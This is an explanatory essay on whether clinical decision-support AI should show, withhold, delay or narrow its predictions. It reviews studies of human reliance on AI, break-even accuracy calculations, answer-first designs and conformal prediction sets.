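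The model may lack information that matters most to the clinician. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed a mock-up to 16 people who care for patients with HIV, including four physicians, three pharmacists and two social workers. The mock-up displayed whether the risk of treatment failing to control the virus was low, medium or high, and which features influenced that prediction. Participants used familiar clinical measures to make sense of the risk level, but said that patients' social circumstances were central to their own assessments.

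Clinicians like these would need a way to add their own evidence, as Miller suggests. The mock-up couldn't show whether this would improve decisions, because it used three illustrative patients whose risk levels the researchers had filled in beforehand.

In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues found that people involved in detecting melanoma had very different ideas of what AI support would look like, and wanted to keep their own clinical skills. Evaluative AI might suit them, but so might a recommendation they see only after making their own decision.

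### Ten clinicians, ten responses

Professionals can respond differently to the same screen, and an average can hide this. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, one clinician agreed with the AI on 49% of images when shown only its estimate, and on 98% when also shown explanations. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and two agreed with the AI on every image in both stages. The average error fell slightly with explanations, but some clinicians became less accurate.

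It is unclear whether experience should decide who sees what. Two of the people Rahman and colleagues interviewed thought that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. Nicolson and colleagues found that age, clinical experience and everything else they had asked about beforehand failed to predict who would benefit, but with only ten participants they could easily have missed a real pattern.

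Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have become more accurate (the correlation between finding them helpful and the change in error was −0.74). Earlier research had suggested that clinicians' opinions of explanations were a poor guide to the explanations' effect. If the correlation holds in a larger group, a hospital could let each clinician try several designs and keep the one she finds useful. It should still measure her accuracy, because the explanations made the group slightly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

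In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) argues that support should depend on the case rather than on fixed traits of the clinician. The same doctor reasons differently when she is tired or overworked, or when a case is unfamiliar. Greengrass has no data on whether his proposed framework works, but his argument is a reason against showing a doctor the same kind of screen for every patient.

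### When there isn't time

Greengrass thinks a useful explanation should help a doctor tell alternatives apart, show which evidence supports or weakens each one, and show what information is missing. That is close to a description of evaluative AI. He also points out that people can compare only a few hypotheses at once. When a case requires comparing more, they tend to settle on an answer too early and become less sensitive to evidence against it.

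On a busy shift, a doctor who is already struggling to keep track of a patient may therefore read only the list for the diagnosis she favours, and so end up with the fixation that the evaluative screen was supposed to prevent. Greengrass calls it "design inversion" when a tool increases the weakness it was meant to reduce.

How much extra time the evidence takes depends on what people have to do with it. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, clinicians took about 20 seconds per image with explanations and 17 without, which wasn't a significant difference. In Trondheim, clinicians replayed parts of the video, compared them with their own assessments and sometimes worked out why they disagreed. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* acknowledges that this slows their work and may disappoint managers who buy an AI system to save time.

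Clinicians at the Trondheim clinic see each child over months or years, so they have time to spend a few minutes on a video. Hanne also stressed that she would be accountable for the final decision, which gave her a reason to check. An intensive care nurse who gets a warning about a patient is just as much an expert, but she has to decide quickly whether to call a doctor and may have other patients waiting. Miller didn't design evaluative AI for that kind of decision.

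## When is withholding the answer better than showing, delaying or narrowing it?

An intensive care nurse who has to decide quickly needs an answer. A doctor with ten minutes has time to look at the evidence, but it isn't obvious why she shouldn't see the AI's answer too. Someone who reasons perfectly never does worse on average for having more information, because she ignores the AI's prediction if it is worthless and otherwise gives it the weight it deserves.

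An ideal reasoner wouldn't need explanations either, as Ziyang Guo and colleagues note in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. She knows the details of the case, the AI's recommendation, and how often the AI is right about cases like this one, so an explanation derived from the same case and recommendation gives her no new information. An explanation-only screen would therefore hide the recommendation, the only part useful to her. An evaluative screen would harm her less, because she could work out the prediction from exact weights if she also knew how common each diagnosis is.

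Hiding the AI's answer can help only people who would misuse it. Many people would, but they may also misuse the evidence they get instead, so we need to know which mistakes do more harm.

### Relying too much, and relying in the wrong cases

People can lose out by following the AI too often or too rarely. They can also follow it about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate these losses. They start with how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree:

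$$\gamma = P(\text{person follows the AI} \mid \text{the AI's answer differs from the person's own})$$

They then compare four scores. *R* is the best possible score, which a person gets by following whichever of the two is more likely to be right in each case. *R*₀ is the score from always following whichever is better overall. *R*ₘ is the best score the person could get while following the AI as often as they actually do, and *B* is their actual score.

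$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}$$

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 photographs of skin lesions, and in each case one of the two is right. Fifty of the photographs are sharp, and the AI is right on 45 of those. The other 50 are blurred, and the AI is right on only 15. The doctor does best by following the AI on the sharp photographs and her own judgment on the blurred ones, which gets 80 right, compared with 60 if she always follows the AI.

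She follows it on 70 of the 100 cases and ignores whether the photograph is sharp, so she gets about 54 right. If she had chosen those 70 cases well, she would have got 72. Her reliance loss is 8/20, or 0.4, and her discrimination loss is 18/20, or 0.9.

Suppose a new screen makes her more sceptical, and she follows the AI on only 50 lesions. That is the ideal rate, so her reliance loss is zero. But if she still ignores the quality of the photograph, she gets only 50 right, four fewer than before. A design that reduces over-reliance can make decisions worse unless it also helps people see which predictions to doubt.

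Guo and colleagues applied their method to three earlier experiments. On the LSAT questions in Bansal and colleagues' study, people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all their loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, even an ideal reasoner could barely have beaten the AI alone, so the experiment had little chance of finding that people and the AI do better together. In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's lost less from how often they followed the AI (reliance loss), but slightly more from misjudging when to follow it (discrimination loss).

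The main estimates probably exaggerate how much people could have gained, because the ideal reasoner learns from the outcomes of the same cases she is judging. The researchers report that their conclusions still held under a more cautious method. They also left out the groups that saw no recommendation, so their analysis doesn't directly measure how well an evaluative screen works.

### A break-even point

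The error rates from the house-price experiment allow a rougher comparison. If the AI is right with probability *p*, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p(1-u) + q(1-p)(1-o)$$

where *u* is under-reliance, *o* is over-reliance, and *q* is the chance that someone who departs from a wrong prediction finds the right answer. In Le and colleagues' recommendation group, *u* was 17.8% and *o* was 73.9%. In the evaluative group they were 24.4% and 53.3%. If everyone who avoids the AI's mistake finds the right answer (*q* = 1), people would get these shares of the houses right:

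| AI alone | Recommendation | Explanation-only | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 52% | 61% |
| 76% | 69% | 56% | 69% |
| 90% | 77% | 57% | 73% |

Only the first row matches the conditions of the experiment. To find where showing the answer overtakes the evaluative screen, we set the two accuracies equal, with *R* for the recommendation group and *E* for the evaluative group:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = q\,\frac{o_R - o_E}{u_E - u_R} \approx 3.1\,q$$

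With *q* = 1, showing the answer is better than withholding it once the AI is right more than about 76% of the time. For the explanation-only screen, the same calculation gives a threshold of only 46%, so hiding the answer without providing labelled evidence for each option would rarely be better than showing it.

The break-even point depends heavily on *q*. A person who rejects one of three price bands and guesses between the other two has a *q* of 0.5, which lowers the break-even point to 61%. With seven diagnoses, someone who rejects a wrong one and guesses among the other six has a *q* of 1/6, which lowers it to 34%. A dermatologist would do much better than guessing, which is a reason to hide answers from experts rather than novices. An evaluative screen may also raise *q* by showing people the alternatives. If *q* were 0.8 with the evaluative screen and 0.5 with a recommendation, the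 break-even point would be about 79%.

(If Le and colleagues calculated over-reliance by their formula instead of their written definition, *q* has to be 1.)

The 76% break-even point is also imprecise. The measured difference in under-reliance between the two groups was 6.6 percentage points, but given the spread of the scores, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 1 to 12 points. That uncertainty alone means the break-even point could be anywhere between 63% and 94%.

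The biggest assumption is that *u* and *o* stay the same as the AI gets better. The experiment used a model that was wrong on half the houses, and people who work with a better one will probably learn to follow it more. In the last row of the table, people who see the recommendation get 77% right, when they could get 90% by copying it. If they noticed this and started copying it, people using the evaluative screen would have to get 90% right to match them.

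The experiment also put the evaluative screen at a disadvantage, because the model was nearly certain about three of the six houses it got wrong. A model with accurate confidence makes most of its mistakes when it is unsure, which is when the evaluative screen seems to have helped most. With a more natural mix of mistakes, the break-even point might be higher. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but in medicine they often aren't.

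### Waiting, asking and answering first

A designer can delay an answer instead of showing it immediately or never showing it. Buçinca and colleagues compared immediate recommendations with three delayed ones, where people had to wait for the recommendation, ask for it or give their own answer first.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

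| Chose the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate recommendation | Delayed recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right (estimated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Delaying the recommendation more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong. But people with no AI did much better on those meals, so delay removed less than half of the harm. Delay also seems to have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on meals where the AI was right. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between immediate and delayed recommendations.

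These figures imply a break-even point of a little under 80%, close to the one from the house-price experiment. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the tasks were very different and both estimates are rough.

The three kinds of delay didn't differ significantly. This is a little surprising, because answering first requires a commitment that waiting doesn't. The study was probably too small to separate them, as each participant saw only three wrong predictions per design.

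The average ratings in this experiment are only weak evidence that people dislike designs that make them think, although researchers often cite it for that claim. People found the delayed designs more complex, but they didn't find the task harder or rate the designs significantly lower for trust or for how much they would like to use them. The stronger evidence is that people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

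Delay also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, they chose both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement 11% of the time with a delay, compared with 2% without one. For other people the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups got better at choosing which ingredient to replace.

### Radiologists who had made up their minds

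Experts may ignore an AI's prediction when it is delayed. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven of them saw the AI's predictions from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the predictions and could revise.

The eight radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of the cases in which they and the AI disagreed. Their final answers were therefore nearly the same as if they had worked without the AI.

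Accuracy was 90% for the radiologists who answered first, 91% for those who saw the predictions immediately, and 94% for the AI alone. These figures are less informative than they seem because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who marked everything as absent would have scored 93%. The rates of missed findings and false alarms are more useful. Radiologists who answered first missed 17% of the findings that were present and raised false alarms on 9% of those that weren't, compared with 16% and 8% for those who saw the predictions immediately. Neither difference was significant.

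For findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree, they also compared accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Answering first lowered accuracy from 96% to 94% when the AI was right, and raised it from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong. Given this trade-off, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 67% of the time, and an AI as accurate as this one would be well above that. But these small differences may be due to chance, since only 19 people took part.

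Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although the researchers had expected answering first to take longer. The radiologists who answered first rated the AI as less useful. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which reduces one of the main benefits of a second view. In Trondheim, Hanne also gave her own assessment first, but the AI's warning about the eighth baby made her replay the video. She had one prediction to consider, while each veterinary radiologist had 33 per image.

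If a doctor gets the AI's help only after she has recorded a diagnosis, she has to admit a mistake to use it. An evaluative screen might avoid this problem because it gives her the evidence while she is still deciding.

### Hiding the answer only when the person is likelier to be right

A program could also hide its prediction in only some cases, ideally those where the person is more likely than the AI to be right. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, built a system that tries to do this. Their 289 participants used five facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

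The system has to estimate how likely a person is to get a given case right. Each participant first judged 20 cases alone. The software turned those answers into rules, such as "if this person has a degree and works long hours, predict a high income", and the participant could edit them. For each new case, the system found ten similar ones with known answers and used the rules to predict how the participant would have judged them. If the participant is predicted to get eight of ten nearly identical cases right, the estimate is close to 80%. If the ten cases are less similar, the estimate moves towards 50%.

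The system then compared this estimate with the AI's confidence. One group saw both figures along with the recommendation. A second group saw the recommendation immediately if the AI was more likely to be right, and otherwise had to answer before seeing it. A third group always saw an explanation, but saw the recommendation only if the AI was more likely to be right.

| What people saw | Correct |
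|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| Recommendation and the AI's confidence | 72.0% |
| Recommendation and both estimates | 75.8% |
| Recommendation immediately, or after their own answer | 76.7% |
| Explanation always, recommendation only when the AI was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

All three new designs were more accurate than both the unaided group and the AI alone, which was right on 70% of the cases. But the gains were less than one case in 20, and only the design that changed the order was significantly better than an ordinary recommendation with a confidence figure (*p* = 0.027). The *p*-value for the design that sometimes hid the answer was 0.078.

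Hiding the answer sometimes hurt performance here too. When the system rated the person as more likely to be right than the AI but the AI was right, people who weren't shown the recommendation did worse than the other two groups. When the AI was right but not confident, they also did significantly worse than people who always saw its answer and confidence. Ma and colleagues suspect that people who often can't see the AI's advice stop relying on it even when it is available.

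No group had the recommendation hidden every time, so the experiment doesn't show that hiding it selectively is better than always hiding it. The group that sometimes had it hidden also saw explanations, which the ordinary recommendation group didn't, so we can't be sure which change helped.

The estimates of people's ability were useful but far from perfect. In a test with 30 people, when only the person or only the AI was right, the system correctly identified which one in 76% of cases. A simpler rule, which favors the AI whenever its confidence is above 70%, did so in 67%. A hospital could use the simpler rule without testing its doctors first. It couldn't replace that testing by asking doctors how sure they are, since in a small pilot study people's confidence wasn't reliably related to their accuracy.

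### A short list instead of one answer

A program can also narrow the choice without making it. Prediction sets do this with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right answer. The usual way to build them is conformal prediction, which uses past cases to decide how long each list needs to be. If *C*(*x*) is the list for case *x*, *y* is the right answer and α is the error rate the designer will accept, then

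$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Suppose a designer wants lists of skin diagnoses that contain the right one at least 90% of the time. For each of 99 past lesions with known diagnoses, she notes the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. She ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th. If it is 15%, the program will list every diagnosis that the model rates at 15% or more. The list may contain one diagnosis for an easy case and four for a hard one.

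The guarantee requires the new patients to resemble the past ones, and it holds only on average. If one lesion in 20 is a melanoma, the lists could leave out every melanoma and still contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time. A designer who cares most about melanoma would need a separate guarantee for it.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested these lists on three tasks in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. People had to recognise objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, name the emotion in online comments, or say what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. In the main experiment, 450 people got either no help, the model's top three options, or a prediction set. The top three and the prediction sets contained the right answer about equally often, and participants knew how often.

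On all three tasks, people did better with prediction sets than with the top three or with no help. In the emotion task, they got 59.1% right with prediction sets and 55.4% with the top three. Prediction sets had no consistent effect on speed.

The benefit was largest when the set contained only one option. But a set of one is a recommendation, and people could tell that the model was confident because there were no alternatives. In a follow-up with larger sets, averaging 2.77 emotions instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets contained only one. The experiment therefore supports showing the answer when the model is confident and several options when it isn't. It doesn't show that prediction sets are better than ordinary recommendations, because no group saw a single answer every time.

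A short list can also mislead people. The model was poor at recognising a few objects, such as bandages and batteries, and people tended to do worse on these objects with its lists than without them.

It also isn't clear how best to use a list of possible answers, or prediction set, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. A list with melanoma and an ordinary mole could mean that the model gives them equal probabilities, or that it gives the mole a much higher one. A doctor who sees calibrated probabilities can tell which is true, but she may then fixate on the more likely diagnosis.

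Evidence could fill this gap. A prediction set could direct people's attention to certain diagnoses, as Le and colleagues suggest, and the evaluative screen would show the evidence for and against each. When the set has only one diagnosis, however, the designer has to decide whether to show it alone, which amounts to a recommendation, or add others that the model rates as unlikely.

### What if people just copied the AI?

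Most experiments compare ways of helping people decide, but a hospital or bank could also let the AI decide. The results so far are discouraging about how much people add. The last column below gives results for people who could see the AI's answer.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | 84% | 82% | 89% |
| Incomes (Ma and colleagues) | 70% | 72% | 72% to 77% |
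| Carbohydrate in meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | 75% | 42% | 56% to 57% |
| Hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | 87% | 51% | 62% to 75% |
| Dog X-rays (Fogliato and colleagues) | 94% | about 90% | 90% to 91% |

(The figure for radiologists alone is an estimate, based on how rarely those who answered first changed their minds.)

People working with the AI clearly beat both people alone and the AI alone on only the first two tasks, where the AI was about as good as people. When the AI was much better, people with its help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. They would have done better by copying its answers, even in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, which was designed to address over-reliance.

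A team that does worse than its AI must be relying on it too little. Yet researchers who study such teams often find that the teams' mistakes come mainly from accepting wrong recommendations, which they call over-reliance. Guo and colleagues discuss this apparent contradiction. The two claims can both be true because the usual measure of over-reliance depends only on each case's outcome, so accepting a wrong recommendation counts as over-reliance even when following the AI was the sensible policy.

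Researchers who study how people and AI can work together often pick tasks that both do about equally well. This makes sense for an experiment, but it makes hiding the AI's answer look better than it would with a stronger AI. Most of the AI systems in these studies were simple or simulated, and newer models would probably beat untrained people by a wider margin on many of the same tasks.

But even if the doctor and the AI are equally accurate, neither can correct the other if they make the same mistakes. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, unaided people correctly answered 80% of the cases that the AI got right, so correct advice could help them only with the other 20%.

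### Which design suits which decision

If the AI is much more accurate than its user, the user should normally see the answer, preferably with a probability. Evaluative AI makes more sense when the two are about equally accurate and the user has information that the model lacks. This comparison should be based on the cases this user will see. A skin-cancer model may do very well on the hospital's usual patients and badly on a group that was rare in its training data. If the program can identify patients from that group, it could show only the evidence in their cases and give its answer in the rest.

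Whether withholding helps also depends on the mistakes users already make. If doctors give the AI's predictions too little weight, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did, hiding the predictions won't help. A clinic could check for this by recording its doctors' answers before and after they see the AI's prediction.

Miller recommends evaluative AI for medium- and high-stakes decisions, but a difference in how harmful the possible mistakes are is a better reason to hide the answer than high stakes alone. If every mistake becomes ten times as harmful, the break-even point stays the same. But suppose the AI tends to be wrong about rare, dangerous diseases, so that accepting its mistakes is three times as harmful as rejecting its correct answers. The break-even point then rises from 76% to about 90%, and hiding the answer makes sense even with a fairly accurate AI.

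People may also be more careful when the stakes are high. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw the AI's predictions from the start accepted 76% of its flags for less urgent findings, compared with 65% among those who gave their own answer first. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the results, so it is weak evidence. But it fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that people over-rely on AI less when they have more to gain from being right, and it suggests that hiding the answer may matter least for the most serious decisions.

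The case for showing the answer is much stronger when time is short. At the speeds in Benk and Miller's experiment, a person could make about 125 decisions an hour with a bare recommendation, but only about 74 with evidence alone. A doctor with a queue of patients has to consider the harm to those she doesn't reach. But the evaluative screen took no longer in the house-price experiment, so a designer should measure the time instead of assuming it.

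Someone who is accountable for a decision needs to be able to give reasons for it, and an evaluative screen helps with that. But she may also need to know if the software's prediction differed from her judgment. A doctor who misses a cancer would find it hard to explain why the hospital's software had predicted it but never showed her the prediction. For decisions like this, it seems better to let her examine the evidence and give her diagnosis, then show her the prediction if it differs. The veterinary study suggests that she may ignore the prediction, so the hospital might also require a second opinion in those cases.

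Preserving people's skills can justify hiding the AI's answer even when showing it would lead to better decisions today. Doctors who always see a prediction may get worse at diagnosis, and then they can't catch the AI's mistakes or manage without it. Answering before seeing the prediction gives them practice on every case, but in Gajos and Mamykina's study, participants who did this learned no more than those who got only feedback. Participants who saw only the explanation learned more than the feedback group.

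A hospital could vary the design by case, for example by hiding the prediction in one routine case in ten and showing it in the rest. If the AI were right 90% of the time and error rates matched those in the house-price experiment, this would lead to about four extra mistakes in every thousand decisions. The hospital could avoid most of those by revealing the prediction before the doctor acts on her diagnosis. We don't know whether one case in ten would be enough practice to keep a doctor's skills from declining.
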